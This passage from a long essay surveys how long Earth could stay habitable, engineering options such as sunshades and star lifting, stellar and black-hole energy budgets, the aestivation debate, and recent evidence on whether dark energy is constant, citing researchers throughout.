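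Some of these results are less reassuring than the paper's title. A level of variation between those two extremes best matched reconstructions of volcanic activity over the past billion years, and plants also died out early in a sizable share of runs at that level. However, the model often cut volcanic activity almost to zero in runs at that level, which probably exaggerates the danger. Zhu and colleagues suggest that later models should prevent such deep cuts.

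Haqq-Misra and Wolf replaced the simple global averages with a three-dimensional climate model that includes clouds, winds and geography. It warms less than the simpler models as the Sun brightens. If temperature holds steady and carbon dioxide falls, plants last another 1.35 billion years if they need at least 10 ppm of carbon dioxide, 1.64 billion if they need 2.9 ppm, the limit Graham and colleagues used, and 1.84 billion if they need only 1 ppm. If carbon dioxide holds steady, heat kills plants in 1.68 billion years if they can survive up to 50 °C, or 1.87 billion if they can survive up to 65 °C.

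The 1 ppm limit is a guess based on plants such as cacti, some of which recycle the carbon dioxide they breathe out, and on water plants that can use carbon dissolved in the sea. Haqq-Misra and Wolf call the figure tentative and ask for laboratory tests. Still, plants may well adapt further in a billion years, since C4 photosynthesis appeared only about 30 million years ago and has since evolved independently at least 62 times. Kiang, Gisriel and colleagues (2026), in *White Paper on Phototrophic Biosignatures*, note that existing estimates assume plants will keep using today's chemistry to capture carbon.

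Clouds add more uncertainty than plants do. Graham and colleagues compare two three-dimensional climate models, both run with about 10% more sunlight than today and roughly today's carbon dioxide. The average temperature is 62 °C in one, which is on the verge of a runaway greenhouse, and 34 °C in the other, an earlier version of the model Haqq-Misra and Wolf use. The runaway would start in only 1.1 billion years in the hotter model, before most of the newer dates for the end of plants, and in about 2.2 billion years in the cooler one. A span of 1.8 billion years is therefore possible but far from settled.

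### Microbes, plants and people

Microbes can last longest. Single-celled life might survive near the poles and on high ground for up to 2.8 billion years, according to work that Haqq-Misra and Wolf cite. Those conditions wouldn't be enough for a human reservation, because people who live outdoors need plants to eat, enough oxygen to breathe, and air cool or dry enough for sweat to work.

Oxygen probably sets the limit for people without technology. The highest permanent towns have about half the oxygen pressure found at sea level, and nobody could live on a tenth. In Ozaki and Reinhard's model, oxygen falls to a tenth of today's level after 1.05 ± 0.16 billion years, so the air would become unbreathable somewhat earlier. Their model assumes a fairly strong thermostat, so the date may be too early if Graham and colleagues are right about weathering. But slower weathering would leave the planet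 hotter. With carbon dioxide fixed at today's level, the average temperature reaches 36 °C after 1.5 billion years, and humid heat above about 35 °C kills people within hours.

Farming would have to change sooner. In Graham and colleagues' two main examples, C3 plants, including wheat, rice and most trees, die out after 500 to 800 million years, while maize survives.

A reservation whose people live in the open air can therefore last about a billion years, or somewhat less. With sealed farms, cooled buildings and machines that make oxygen from water, people could stay until the water ran out, but they would live much as astronauts do on a space station.

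### Ways to extend the span

People confined to Earth could offset part of the Sun's brightening themselves by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. They could also keep plants supplied with carbon dioxide. Volcanoes release about 330 million tons of it a year, less than a hundredth of what people now emit by burning fossil fuels. When those fuels were gone, people could bake carbon dioxide out of limestone, as cement works do, if they kept the leftover lime from absorbing it again. But extra carbon dioxide also warms the planet, so without a way to offset that warming, plants would die from heat instead of starvation.

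A sunshade would offset the Sun's brightening, which drives the long-term decline in oxygen. When Ozaki and Reinhard held the Sun at its present brightness in their model, that decline disappeared. The natural place for a shade is L1, a point about 1.5 million kilometers from Earth toward the Sun, where an object can stay in line with both. *The Runaway Greenhouse* (2012) describes a proposal to put millions of small shades there to block 1.8% of sunlight, enough to cancel about 200 million years of brightening. Canceling a billion years of brightening would mean blocking 9%, which by a rough calculation would take at least 14 million square kilometers of shade, about the area of Antarctica. The shade would need constant upkeep, since the Sun will not dim again while it remains an ordinary star. It might be visible from other stars. *Transit Detection of a "Starshade" at the Inner Lagrange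 Point* (2017) considers how astronomers could spot such a shade as its planet passed in front of its star.

Moving Earth would work too. In *Astronomical engineering*, Korycansky, Laughlin and Adams (2001) propose steering a large icy body past the planet about once every 6,000 years. Each pass would pull Earth slightly outward. The body would then swing past Jupiter to regain the energy it had lost, so Jupiter would supply most of the energy for the move. About a million passes would take Earth to one and a half times its present distance from the Sun, where, 6.3 billion years from now, it would get as much sunlight as it does today. The move requires as much energy as the Sun emits in 26 days. However, the body would be over 200 kilometers across and would pass less than 4,000 kilometers above the ground. Schröder and Smith warn that a close pass could turn into a collision, or that the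 changes could make the planets' orbits unstable.

Removing gas from the Sun, known as star lifting, would slow its fusion. In Harry's simulation, removing 13% of the Sun's mass over 5.1 billion years keeps Earth in the habitable zone, where a planet can have liquid water, for 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion. This takes more than 20 million times the power Earth receives as sunlight, so star lifting makes sense only for a builder who also wants the gas.

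### The red-giant Sun

About 5.4 billion years from now, the Sun will be 84% brighter than today and will have used up the hydrogen in its core. It will then swell into a red giant. Schröder and Smith calculate that it will reach its greatest size 7.59 billion years from now, when it will be 256 times as wide and 2,730 times as bright as it is today. Its surface will then be farther out than Earth's present orbit.

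Astronomers disagree about whether Earth will survive the Sun's expansion into a giant star. The Sun will lose about a third of its mass as it swells, which will weaken its gravity and let Earth drift outward. But Earth's gravity will also raise a tidal bulge on the Sun, which will drag the planet back inward. Schröder and Smith found that this drag will be strong enough for the Sun to swallow Earth. Esseldeurs, Mathis and Decin (2026), in *The fate of Earth during the Sun's giant phases*, used newer tidal calculations, which give a weaker drag, and concluded that Earth will probably escape. They call the outcome uncertain because two estimates of how fast a similar aging star is losing mass differ by a factor of about 80, and observations of some double stars suggest that tides are stronger than the new calculations predict.

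The surface will be uninhabitable either way, since Earth will receive over a thousand times today's sunlight. Harry proposes to hide the Sun completely behind a shade 700,000 kilometers across, just outside the Moon's orbit. By Harry's own figures for the Sun's size and distance, the shade would need to be closer to a million kilometers across. If the shade failed, life on Earth would die within hours, so Harry adds a spare shade that could cover the planet for a month.

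Earth would need artificial light if a shade blocked all its sunlight. Harry would produce it by fusing hydrogen and helium from the giant planets, which could match Earth's present sunlight for 9.1 quadrillion years. Lighting Earth for 100 trillion years, about as long as stars will keep shining, would use about 1% of the fuel. The fuel lies outside a terrestrial reservation, so whoever owned the rest of the solar system would have to donate it.

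### A custodian's choice

A custodian with a Dyson swarm would already control how much sunlight reached Earth. As the Sun brightened, the custodian could let through a smaller share to keep Earth's supply at today's level. This would save energy, because Earth would need 9% less sunlight than it would naturally receive after a billion years, and 46% less after 5.4 billion years. The main burden would be managing the swarm's waste heat, which the custodian would have to do anyway.

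People on the reservation could not provide the shade themselves, because it would have to be in space, outside their territory. They would depend on the custodian to keep it working for longer than animals have existed. How long the reservation lasted would depend largely on what a capable custodian chose to do. If the custodian left the whole solar system untouched, the reservation would last about a billion years. With a shade it could last more than 5 billion years, and with artificial light it could outlast the stars.

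## How long the universe's energy lasts

Stars will keep shining for up to about 100 trillion years, which is 50,000 to 100,000 times as long as Earth will stay habitable without help. But they will give off nearly all their light in the first tenth of that time, and a civilization with better ways of getting energy from matter wouldn't need them.

### Why small stars last longest

A star lasts as long as its fuel divided by the rate at which it burns that fuel. Heavier stars have more hydrogen, but their cores are hotter and burn it much faster. For small stars, the astrophysicists Adams and Laughlin (1997), in *A Dying Universe*, use the approximation

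lifetime = 10 billion years × (M ÷ M☉)^−α,

where M is the star's mass, M☉ is the Sun's mass and α is between 3 and 4. A star with half the Sun's mass therefore lasts 80 to 160 billion years.

The smallest stars also use a larger share of their fuel. The Sun's core doesn't mix with the layers above it, so the Sun will burn only about 10% of its hydrogen during its main sequence, the long steady phase of a star's life. A star with less than about a quarter of the Sun's mass mixes throughout, which carries fresh hydrogen into its core. Adams, Laughlin and Graves (2004), in *Red Dwarfs and the End of the Main Sequence*, report that a star with a tenth of the Sun's mass burns nearly all of its hydrogen. It therefore has about as much usable fuel as the Sun.

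Astronomers call these small, cool stars red dwarfs. They make up about three-quarters of the stars near the Sun, according to *Living With a Red Dwarf* (2023). In the models Adams and colleagues describe, a red dwarf of 0.25 solar masses burns hydrogen for about 1 trillion years. One of 0.08 solar masses, the minimum needed to sustain fusion, lasts 12 trillion years. *Living With a Red Dwarf* gives a shorter limit of about 1 trillion years for stars below 0.2 solar masses.

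The universe is too young for any red dwarf to have grown old, so these lifetimes come from models. A simple energy calculation supports the longer figure. The smallest stars start about a ten-thousandth as bright as the Sun and later brighten about tenfold. Their hydrogen would last 12 trillion years if they averaged a two-thousandth of the Sun's output.

### When the light goes out

Adams and Laughlin call the period in which stars shine the *stelliferous era*. Its length depends partly on how long galaxies can make new stars. At present rates, galaxies like the Milky Way would use up their gas in 5 to 15 billion years. If star formation slows in proportion to the remaining gas, a galaxy with 10¹⁰ solar masses of gas takes 23 times as long, or 120 to 350 billion years, to get down to its last solar mass. Dying stars return some of their gas, which makes the time three or four times as long,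 and gas falling in from outside could at most double it.

These corrections give at most about 3 trillion years. Adams and Laughlin allow a range of 1 to 100 trillion years because star formation might slow more sharply as gas runs low, but they note that it might stop once the gas becomes too thin. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a guide to research on the far future, calls the length of the era "still very, very uncertain."

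Most starlight will be gone well before 100 trillion years from now. Adams and colleagues forecast that the Milky Way's brightness will stay roughly constant until about 800 billion years from now, because aging red dwarfs will brighten almost enough to make up for the heavier stars that die. It will then decline slowly for about 7 trillion years and drop rapidly after that.

The constant level must be far below today's brightness. Fusion turns 0.7% of hydrogen's mass into energy, and stars are about 70% hydrogen, so even fusing all of a star's hydrogen releases only 0.5% of the star's mass. At their present output, the stars in the affectable universe would reach that limit in about 110 billion years. Even if all the gas between them also turned into stars, their average output over 800 billion years could be no more than about a fifth of today's.

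A few very dim stars might last longer. Later generations of stars will contain more of the elements heavier than helium, which trap heat. Adams and Laughlin suggest that objects with half the mass of today's smallest stars could then burn hydrogen while having clouds of ice and a surface temperature of about 0 °C. They would be less than a thousandth as bright as the dimmest stars today, so they could extend the era but would add little light.

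### After the stars

Adams and Laughlin divide the rest of the future by its main source of energy.

| Era | Years after the Big Bang | Main source of energy |
|---|---|---|
| Stelliferous | 10⁶ to 10¹⁴ | Fusion in stars |
| Degenerate | 10¹⁵ to 10³⁷ | Annihilation of dark matter and decay of protons |
| Black hole | 10³⁸ to 10¹⁰⁰ | Evaporation of black holes |
| Dark | After 10¹⁰⁰ | Almost none |

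The degenerate era is named after the extremely dense matter in dead stars. White dwarfs, the remains of stars like the Sun, will contain 88% of the mass in stellar objects. Most of the rest will be in brown dwarfs, which are too small to burn hydrogen. Two brown dwarfs will occasionally collide and form a new star. After about 10¹⁹ years, close encounters will have thrown most dead stars out of their galaxies.

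White dwarfs might capture dark matter particles, which would annihilate one another inside and keep the stars slightly warm. Each star would give off about a trillionth of the Sun's current output, so a galaxy of 100 billion of them would be dimmer than the Sun is now. This requires dark matter to be made of particles that annihilate one another, which nobody has confirmed.

The proton's lifetime is the largest uncertainty in the timetable. The dates in the table assume that protons decay after about 10³⁷ years, but experiments have only set lower limits on their lifetime. If protons last much longer, so will dead stars. Black holes slowly evaporate by emitting radiation, as the physicist Stephen Hawking predicted. One with the Sun's mass emits only about 10⁻²⁸ watts.

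Adams and Laughlin wrote just before astronomers discovered that the expansion of space is accelerating. The discovery hardly affects the dates for stars, because gravity holds each galaxy together. But if dark energy is constant, each isolated group of galaxies has a finite supply of energy. Without dark energy, ever-larger regions of space could have kept collapsing into black holes, which would have supplied energy forever. A dead star that leaves its group is also permanently lost once it has drifted more than 17.3 billion light years away, the limit Ord gives.

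### How much energy is left

Converting all 3.2 × 10⁵⁰ kilograms of stars in the affectable universe into energy would release 2.9 × 10⁶⁷ joules. According to *The long-term evolution of stellar activity* (2016), fusion turns only about 0.07% of a Sun-like star's mass into energy on the main sequence. If every star did the same, the total would be 2 × 10⁶⁴ joules.

That share is too low for small red dwarfs, which burn nearly all their hydrogen and so release about 0.5% of their mass as energy. If they make up a quarter of the stars' mass, the average rises to 0.18% and the total to 5 × 10⁶⁴ joules. A reasonable estimate for all future starlight is therefore about 3 × 10⁶⁴ joules. Judging by the background light of the sky, stars in the same region have already emitted about that much.

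Black holes can release far more energy from the same matter. Gas that spirals toward a black hole forms a disc, where friction heats it until it glows. The gas can keep losing energy this way until it reaches the innermost stable orbit, after which it falls in. If the black hole doesn't spin, matter in that orbit has √(8/9), or 94.3%, of its original energy, having given up the other 5.7%. Matter can orbit closer to a spinning black hole and give up more of its energy, up to a theoretical maximum of 42%.

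| Source | Share of mass released | Joules |
|---|---|---|
| Starlight, if every star is like the Sun | 0.07% | 2 × 10⁶⁴ |
| Starlight, if a quarter of the mass is in small red dwarfs | 0.18% | 5 × 10⁶⁴ |
| All the hydrogen in stars, fully burned | 0.5% | 1.4 × 10⁶⁵ |
| Stars dropped into black holes that don't spin | 5.7% | 1.6 × 10⁶⁶ |
| All ordinary matter dropped into the same black holes | 5.7% | 3.3 × 10⁶⁷ |
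| All ordinary matter dropped into black holes with maximum spin | 42% | 2.5 × 10⁶⁸ |

Black holes could thus yield about a thousand times as much energy as starlight. But most ordinary matter is gas that may be too thin to collect, so a safer estimate counts only the matter in stars, which could yield about 50 times as much energy as starlight. Even that would require the civilization to take stars apart, feed them to black holes at a controlled rate and capture the radiation.

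A total of 3 × 10⁶⁴ joules equals about 24 billion years of the stars' present output, and the range in the first two rows equals about 15 to 40 billion years. Earth receives 5.5 × 10³³ joules of sunlight in a billion habitable years. The endowment's longer life therefore multiplies its advantage over Earth in total light by only 15 to 40, although the dates alone suggest a factor of 100,000.

A civilization that relied on starlight would also miss the light that stars emitted before it reached them. If the region's stars kept their present output, they would emit 3.8 × 10⁶⁴ joules in the 30 billion years the civilization would need to reach half of the galaxies, more than the central estimate for all their future light. Their output will fall, and red dwarfs will have used little of their fuel by then, so plenty of starlight would remain, but the loss could be large. A civilization that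 drew its energy from black holes would lose little, because stars keep more than 99% of their mass even after shining for their whole lives.

### Saving energy for later

A civilization that stores fuel can decide when to use it. If it fused all of the Sun's hydrogen at a rate that produced as much power as Earth receives in sunlight, the supply would last 1.6 × 10²⁰ years, over a million times as long as the stelliferous era. The lifetime of the stars therefore doesn't limit how long the civilization can live, although using the fuel slowly doesn't increase the total energy it provides.

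To save hydrogen for fusion, the civilization would have to put out its stars or take them apart. If it planned to get its energy from black holes instead, it could let the stars burn. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that starlight carries off so little mass that there would be little reason to stop it.

The location of fuel also matters once groups of galaxies become isolated. Hooper's scheme for moving stars into the Local Group works best for stars of 0.2 to 1 solar mass. Heavier stars tend to burn out on the way, and lighter ones often give too little power to outrun the expansion. Sandberg and colleagues consider sending back matter of every kind. With perfect rockets that could use any matter as fuel, including dark matter, a civilization might bring home about 8% of the mass it could reach, or some 2,700 times the mass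 of a typical supercluster. Without dark matter and thin gas, it would bring home about a hundredth as much.

### Waiting for the cold

Sandberg and colleagues also propose that a civilization could do far more with its energy by waiting. They assume that it wants to compute as much as possible, whether to run minds or to gain knowledge. Erasing one bit of information in surroundings at temperature T takes at least

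E = kT ln 2

joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. This is Landauer's limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer. Computers could in principle do most of their work reversibly, without erasing anything, but they would still need to erase bits to correct errors.

Space is now at 2.7 kelvins, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. At that temperature, erasing a bit takes at least 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. The radiation cools as space expands, and after more than a trillion years it will reach a floor of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins. In ΛCDM, the accelerating expansion itself produces faint radiation that stays at that temperature. Each joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. By this estimate, Earth's mass, converted to energy then, could power more computing than the whole observable universe could today.

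The paper offers this as a reason why astronomers see no aliens, who might have settled their galaxies and gone to sleep until the universe cools. The idea is called the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers.

Waiting would also make distant galaxies less useful for a computation whose results must be combined in one place. Those galaxies would have to send their results before expansion cut them off about 150 billion years from now, when space will be only about 6,000 times colder than today. By 500 billion years from now, it will be roughly another billion times colder. Ord estimates that, if temperature were the only limit, one galaxy computing then could do about as much as a billion galaxies that had to finish before the cutoff.

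A civilization could not achieve the full factor of 10³⁰ even on Sandberg and colleagues' own figures. Erasing a bit gives off heat, which the civilization has to radiate away before erasing the next one. Near the floor temperature, a civilization the size of a supercluster would need about 10¹⁷ years to cool after erasing a single bit. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, quantum effects also replace heat as the main cause of errors, so further cooling no longer makes memory more reliable.

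Their more realistic case assumes a temperature of 10⁻⁸ kelvins, where a joule goes about 300 million times as far as it does now. Using up a supercluster's ordinary matter at that temperature takes 6 × 10⁴⁴ years, much longer than the 10³⁷ years that Adams and Laughlin assume protons last. In another case, the civilization uses up the matter within 10³³ years. Using energy faster warms it to about eight millionths of a kelvin and cuts the gain to a factor of about 360,000. Both cases assume that the civilization can radiate heat from a sphere more than 300 million light years across, and it would run hotter with a smaller sphere.

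### The case against waiting

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that a civilization has no reason to wait while it can still reach resources it hasn't used up. Erasing a bit removes disorder from a computer's memory, and that disorder has to go somewhere. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to move it into surroundings at temperature T. Any matter that is not yet in equilibrium can take up the disorder, though Sandberg and colleagues assume that it must go into the sky.

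Suppose a civilization has a hot body and a cold one. An engine running between them can power the erasures and put the disorder into the cold body until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase is

N = (S_max − S) ÷ (k ln 2),

where S is the present entropy, the physical measure of disorder, of the two bodies together, and S_max is the most they could have with the same energy. The temperature of the sky doesn't appear in the formula, so the civilization can erase just as many bits now as later.

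A colder sky helps only when the civilization's matter has all reached one temperature. If the civilization then drew power continuously as the sky cooled, the temperature difference would stay tiny and yield almost nothing. If it insulated its matter and waited, the yield would grow almost in proportion to how far the sky had cooled. Even then, it could first trap some of the background radiation in an insulated container and use that as its second body. It would have to wait only after it controlled all the matter within reach.

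Bennett and colleagues add that the late gain might not exist. Their calculation treats the sky as an unlimited heat sink, but the background radiation keeps thinning, and a civilization may be able to reach only a finite amount of it.

Their reply removes the reason to sleep, but a civilization that computes now might still get part of the benefit of the later cold, as long as it doesn't release its waste heat into the sky in the meantime. This is hard to do, and an ordinary Dyson swarm doesn't manage it because it constantly gives off waste heat.

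The two sides agree on how many joules the endowment contains but disagree on how much computing each joule could power. Waiting to use the energy might not increase that amount at all, or might multiply it by several hundred thousand or even several hundred million. A terrestrial reservation would get none of this gain, because its people would live on sunlight as it arrived and their bodies work at 310 kelvins, where erasing a bit takes over 100 times as much energy as it does in space today.

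## What changes if dark energy is not constant

The limit of 16.5 billion light years applies if the density of dark energy never changes. Observations since 2024 suggest that it may be falling. If it falls fast enough that the expansion of space permanently stops accelerating but never reverses, an expanding civilization has no fixed limit. In other models, the limit only shifts, space eventually collapses, or its expansion eventually tears galaxies apart. The evidence is too weak to choose between these futures, but none that cosmologists have fitted to the data would raise Earth's share much more than tenfold.

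### The evidence

Cosmologists study dark energy by measuring how fast space expanded at different times, using three main kinds of observation. The radiation left over from the Big Bang shows how much matter the early universe contained. Sound waves in the hot early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be one particular distance apart, and cosmologists use that distance as a ruler. Type Ia supernovae, a kind of exploding star, have nearly the same true brightness, so their apparent brightness shows how far away they are.

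Most analyses fit these observations with the formula

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a),

where w₀ is the value of *w* today, wₐ measures how much it changes, and *a* is the scale factor. Constant dark energy has w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0. In 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which had used 14 million galaxies and quasars to measure the ruler, reported a best fit of −0.75 and −0.86. That fit included supernovae from another project, the Dark Energy Survey, and differed from a constant by 4.2σ. The survey's team then recalibrated its supernovae, and the difference fell to 3.2σ.

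| Data combined with the Big Bang radiation | Difference from a constant |
|---|---|
| DESI alone | 3.1σ |
| DESI and the original Dark Energy Survey supernovae | 4.2σ |
| DESI and the recalibrated supernovae | 3.2σ |
| DESI and Union3.1, another supernova collection | 3.4σ |
| DESI and the full Dark Energy Survey | 3.0σ |
| The same, without supernovae | 2.6σ |

*Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the last two rows, which add the survey's measurements of how galaxies cluster and how their gravity bends light. The survey's data alone differ from constant dark energy by 2.2σ. The 2.6σ result matters because no error in supernova calibration can explain it. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported in November that the survey's final results don't quite fit the standard model.

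A catalogue from September 2026 merges the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae with an older collection, Pantheon+, for a total of 2,884. *Supernovae Unite* (2026) gives a difference from constant dark energy of 3.1σ or 3.3σ, depending on the statistical method, but a Bayesian comparison of the same models only weakly favours changing dark energy. A companion paper on the supernovae's host galaxies, also titled *Supernovae Unite* (2026), finds that the three main supernova collections now agree with one another and that each gives a difference of about 3σ.

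### What 3σ is worth

If dark energy were constant and the error estimates were right, chance would produce a 3σ difference about once in 370 tries, a 3.2σ difference about once in 700, and a 4.2σ difference about once in 37,000. Because these figures assume that dark energy is constant, they don't give the odds that it is. A Bayesian comparison comes closer by comparing how probable each model makes the data, which penalizes a model whose adjustable numbers could have fitted almost anything. Lahav and Shah cite an analysis in which 3.2σ corresponds to odds of only 5 to 1 in favor of change. Someone who started with even odds should then put the chance of change at 83%, while someone who started at 10 to 1 in favor of a constant should still favor a constant by 2 to 1.

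The argument that dark energy changes is that each kind of data fits ΛCDM well alone but requires a different amount of matter. DESI's distances are about 2% shorter than ΛCDM predicts from the Big Bang radiation, while the nearest supernovae are about 2% too far away. Under ΛCDM, the cosmological data also limit the combined mass of the three kinds of neutrino to less than 0.048 electronvolts, but laboratory experiments show it must be at least 0.058. Letting dark energy change raises the limit to 0.129, which removes the conflict.

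One argument against a change in dark energy is that the history fitted to the data is strange. According to Turner (2025), in *ΛCDM*, the density of dark energy would have risen to a peak when space was two-thirds of its present size and fallen ever since. While it was rising, *w* was below −1, which the simplest physical models of changing dark energy don't allow. Turner tried several of these models, in which a field filling space slowly loses energy, and none fitted DESI's distances much better than a constant did. Also, analyses that assume *w* is constant get −0.97 ± 0.02, and if dark energy had changed so much, it would be a coincidence for the average to come out so close to −1.

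The conflict may also come from one poorly measured number, the fraction of the Big Bang radiation that electrons scattered on its way to Earth. Estimates that use the Planck satellite's large-scale data range from about 0.052 to 0.063. A value above 0.07 would make constant dark energy the better explanation, and one analysis without those data gives 0.078 ± 0.013.

Lahav and Shah judge the evidence that dark energy changes "Not Proven", a verdict from Scottish law. They note that other differences of 2σ to 3σ have disappeared as data improved. The Rubin Observatory in Chile should help astronomers collect a hundred times as many supernovae as they have now. If the best-fit values stay where they are, a few years of its data would probably be enough to reach 5σ.

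Researchers also dispute whether the expansion is accelerating at all. In 2025 Son and colleagues argued that a supernova's brightness depends on the age of the stars that produced it. Distant supernovae come from younger stars, so if younger stars produce dimmer explosions, those supernovae would look farther away than they are, and the expansion would seem to accelerate when it doesn't. Wiseman and colleagues replied in 2026 in *Still Accelerating*, and Lahav and Shah side with the reply. But Turner notes that DESI's distances, without supernovae or the Big Bang radiation, best fit an expansion that is already slowing, though the fit has a large uncertainty.

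### If dark energy keeps fading

Whether the reachable region has a limit depends on how *w* behaves in the far future. If *w* settles at a constant value and dark energy dominates, the expansion rate H falls in proportion to a^(−3(1+w)/2). The comoving distance light can cover is then the sum of steps proportional to

a^((3w − 1)/2) da.

This sum is finite only if *w* is below −1/3, which is also the condition for the expansion to accelerate. Ord uses the same threshold. A constant *w* of −0.97 would change little. By the calculation used for ΛCDM, it would extend the limit by nearly 5% and the volume by about 15%.

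The standard formula with a negative wₐ gives a very different future. As *a* grows, *w* rises past −1/3 and eventually becomes positive. Dark energy then thins out faster than matter, and the universe expands almost as if dark energy had never existed. The distance light covers grows in proportion to the square root of *a*, without limit.

Lahav and Shah illustrate this with w₀ = −0.75 and wₐ = −0.85, and write that matter will dominate again in about 6 billion years. With their numbers, the acceleration stops at roughly that time, but dark energy would still make up about 80% of the total, and matter would not overtake it for about 57 billion years.

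Integrating their model forward shows that the gain arrives slowly. Light leaving today would pass the 16.5-billion-light-year limit after about 31 billion years. In a trillion years it would cover 124 billion light years, enclosing 430 times the volume of the affectable universe, or about 9 trillion galaxies at today's density. In 100 trillion years, when the last stars are going out, it would cover 840 billion light years and enclose a volume about 130,000 times that of the affectable universe. The milder values that Abbott and colleagues favor, −0.82 and −0.63, give 116 billion light years after a trillion years, so the result doesn't depend much on which recent fit is used.

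The starlight the civilization could collect would grow much less than the volume it could reach, because most stars would have burned out before anyone arrived. The matter would remain, and if the civilization could use it and protons last 10³⁷ years, the reachable volume could in principle grow by a further factor of 10²³ before the matter decayed.

If dark energy faded as the standard formula predicts, several earlier results would also change:

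- Delay would no longer put any galaxy permanently out of reach. A civilization that waited a billion years would arrive later but could still reach everything.
- Any settlement could eventually send a message home, and the Local Group would not become isolated.
- A probe that coasts would still have a limit, because it keeps losing speed as space expands. One launched at half the speed of light would get about 21 billion light years, compared with 4 billion under constant dark energy. Going farther would mean stopping to launch again.
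- Space would cool much more slowly. After a trillion years it would be only 16 times colder than today, so a civilization waiting to compute more cheaply would have to wait far longer. However, the temperature would have no floor, and Ord notes that a scheme Dyson proposed in 1979 for getting unlimited computation from limited energy might then work.

### How much depends on the formula

These estimates extend a formula well beyond the data behind it. DESI's measurements go back to when space was 30% of its present size, but the estimate for 100 trillion years assumes that the same straight line still describes *w* when space is 326 times its present size. Nothing in the data supports that assumption, and cosmologists chose the formula because it is a simple way to describe the past.

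Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy*, fitted five formulas for dark energy to the same observations. All five describe the past about equally well, and they differ from constant dark energy by 2.1σ to 3.7σ, depending on the formula and the supernova data used. Extending them into the future gives contradictory answers.

In one of the five, named after Barboza and Alcaniz, *w* rises a little and then returns to its present value, which is −0.84 in the fit with recalibrated supernovae, so the expansion would accelerate forever. Integrating that fit gives a limit of about 24 billion light years, which encloses three times the volume of the affectable universe.

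In another formula, which uses an exponential, *w* eventually settles at w₀ − wₐ. That value is −0.29 with the recalibrated Dark Energy Survey supernovae, which is just above −1/3, so the reachable region has no limit. With the Pantheon+ supernovae it is −0.39, and the region is finite. The uncertainty in either number is larger than the gap between them, so even proof that dark energy has weakened would not show whether the reachable region is finite.

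### If the universe collapses

Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, explain the observations with a physical model instead of a formula. In their model, dark energy has two parts. One is the energy of a very light hypothetical particle called an axion, which stayed nearly constant in the early universe and is now falling. The other is a constant with a negative value. Measured against today's total energy density, their best fit is

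0.28 (matter) + 2.33 (axion) − 1.61 (constant) = 1.

The square of the expansion rate is proportional to this sum. Matter and the axion's energy thin out as space grows, but the negative constant stays the same, so the sum eventually reaches zero. The expansion then stops and reverses. In the best fit, this happens about 11 billion years from now, when space is 1.69 times its present size. The universe finishes collapsing about 9 billion years later, at an age of 33.3 billion years. With average parameter values instead of the best-fitting ones, its lifespan is 40.3 billion years.

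Collapse would shorten the time available far more than the distance. A rough integration of the best fit suggests that light could still cover about 15 billion light years before the end, but a civilization would reach most of that volume too late to use it. Light leaving today would have covered only about 8 billion light years when the expansion stopped, an eighth of the affectable universe by volume. Even a civilization expanding at light speed could capture only about 3 billion years' worth of the region's present starlight, compared with a total future supply of about 24 billion years' worth. People confined to Earth would lose nothing, because the planet would become uninhabitable long before the collapse, so Earth's share of the starlight would rise about eightfold.

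The evidence for collapse is weak. Luu and colleagues used the supernova data that gave 4.2σ, before the recalibration. A cosmological constant of zero, which would let the universe expand forever, also fits their data. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, fitted a different field to similar data and put the probability of eventual collapse at 93.8%, but in their model's best fit the universe never collapses. The percentage is the share of the allowed parameter range that leads to collapse, so it depends on which values they considered plausible beforehand. Lahav and Shah expect no collapse unless new physics turns up.

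### If dark energy strengthens

If *w* stayed below −1, the density of dark energy would keep rising, and distances would become infinite within a finite time. Cosmologists call this the Big Rip. For a constant *w*, integrating the expansion rate gives a time of roughly

11.5 billion years ÷ (−1 − w).

At *w* = −1.1, the Rip would come in about 115 billion years. The limit on travel would shrink to 14.3 billion light years, reducing the reachable volume by about a third. Gravity would hold galaxies and planetary systems together almost until the Rip. A standard estimate is that, at this value of *w*, a system breaks up a little more than one orbital period beforehand. The Milky Way would lose the stars at the Sun's distance from its center about 260 million years before the Rip. A planet with a one-year orbit would leave its star just over a year before it, and atoms would break up last.

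Current data make an early Rip unlikely. Two standard errors below the estimate of *w* = −0.97 is about −1.01, which would put the Rip nearly 900 billion years away. The fits with changing dark energy do have *w* below −1, but only in the past.

### A conjectured limit of 2 trillion years

Vafa (2025), in *On the Origin and Fate of Our Universe*, argues from string theory that even constant dark energy cannot last. The argument relies on a conjecture that expansion can never stretch a region the size of the Planck length beyond c/H, the distance at which space recedes at the speed of light. The Planck length is about 10⁻³⁵ meters, and the usual picture of space probably fails below it. The distance c/H is now about 10⁶¹ Planck lengths. Under constant dark energy, space grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) roughly every 17 billion years, so growing by a factor of 10⁶¹ takes about 140 such steps.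 If the conjecture holds, the present state of the universe could therefore last at most about 2 trillion years.

The conjecture matches patterns found in string theory, but nobody has proved it, and no experiment has confirmed string theory. A limit of 2 trillion years would hardly affect how far a civilization could travel, since at light speed it would reach 99% of the affectable universe's galaxies within 100 billion years. The limit would, however, cut off some of the light from the smallest stars and rule out plans to make fuel last longer than 2 trillion years.

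### How much this matters for Earth's share

The table gives the change in reachable volume for each future, compared with ΛCDM. A positive number means a larger endowment and so a smaller share for Earth.

| Future | Change in volume | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Constant *w* of −0.97 | 15% more | +0.06 |
| Constant *w* of −1.1 | a third less | −0.2 |
| Collapse in 20 billion years | about a quarter less | −0.1 |
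| Barboza–Alcaniz formula | 3 times | +0.5 |
| Standard formula, after 1 trillion years | 430 times | +2.6 |
| Standard formula, after 100 trillion years | 130,000 times | +5.1 |

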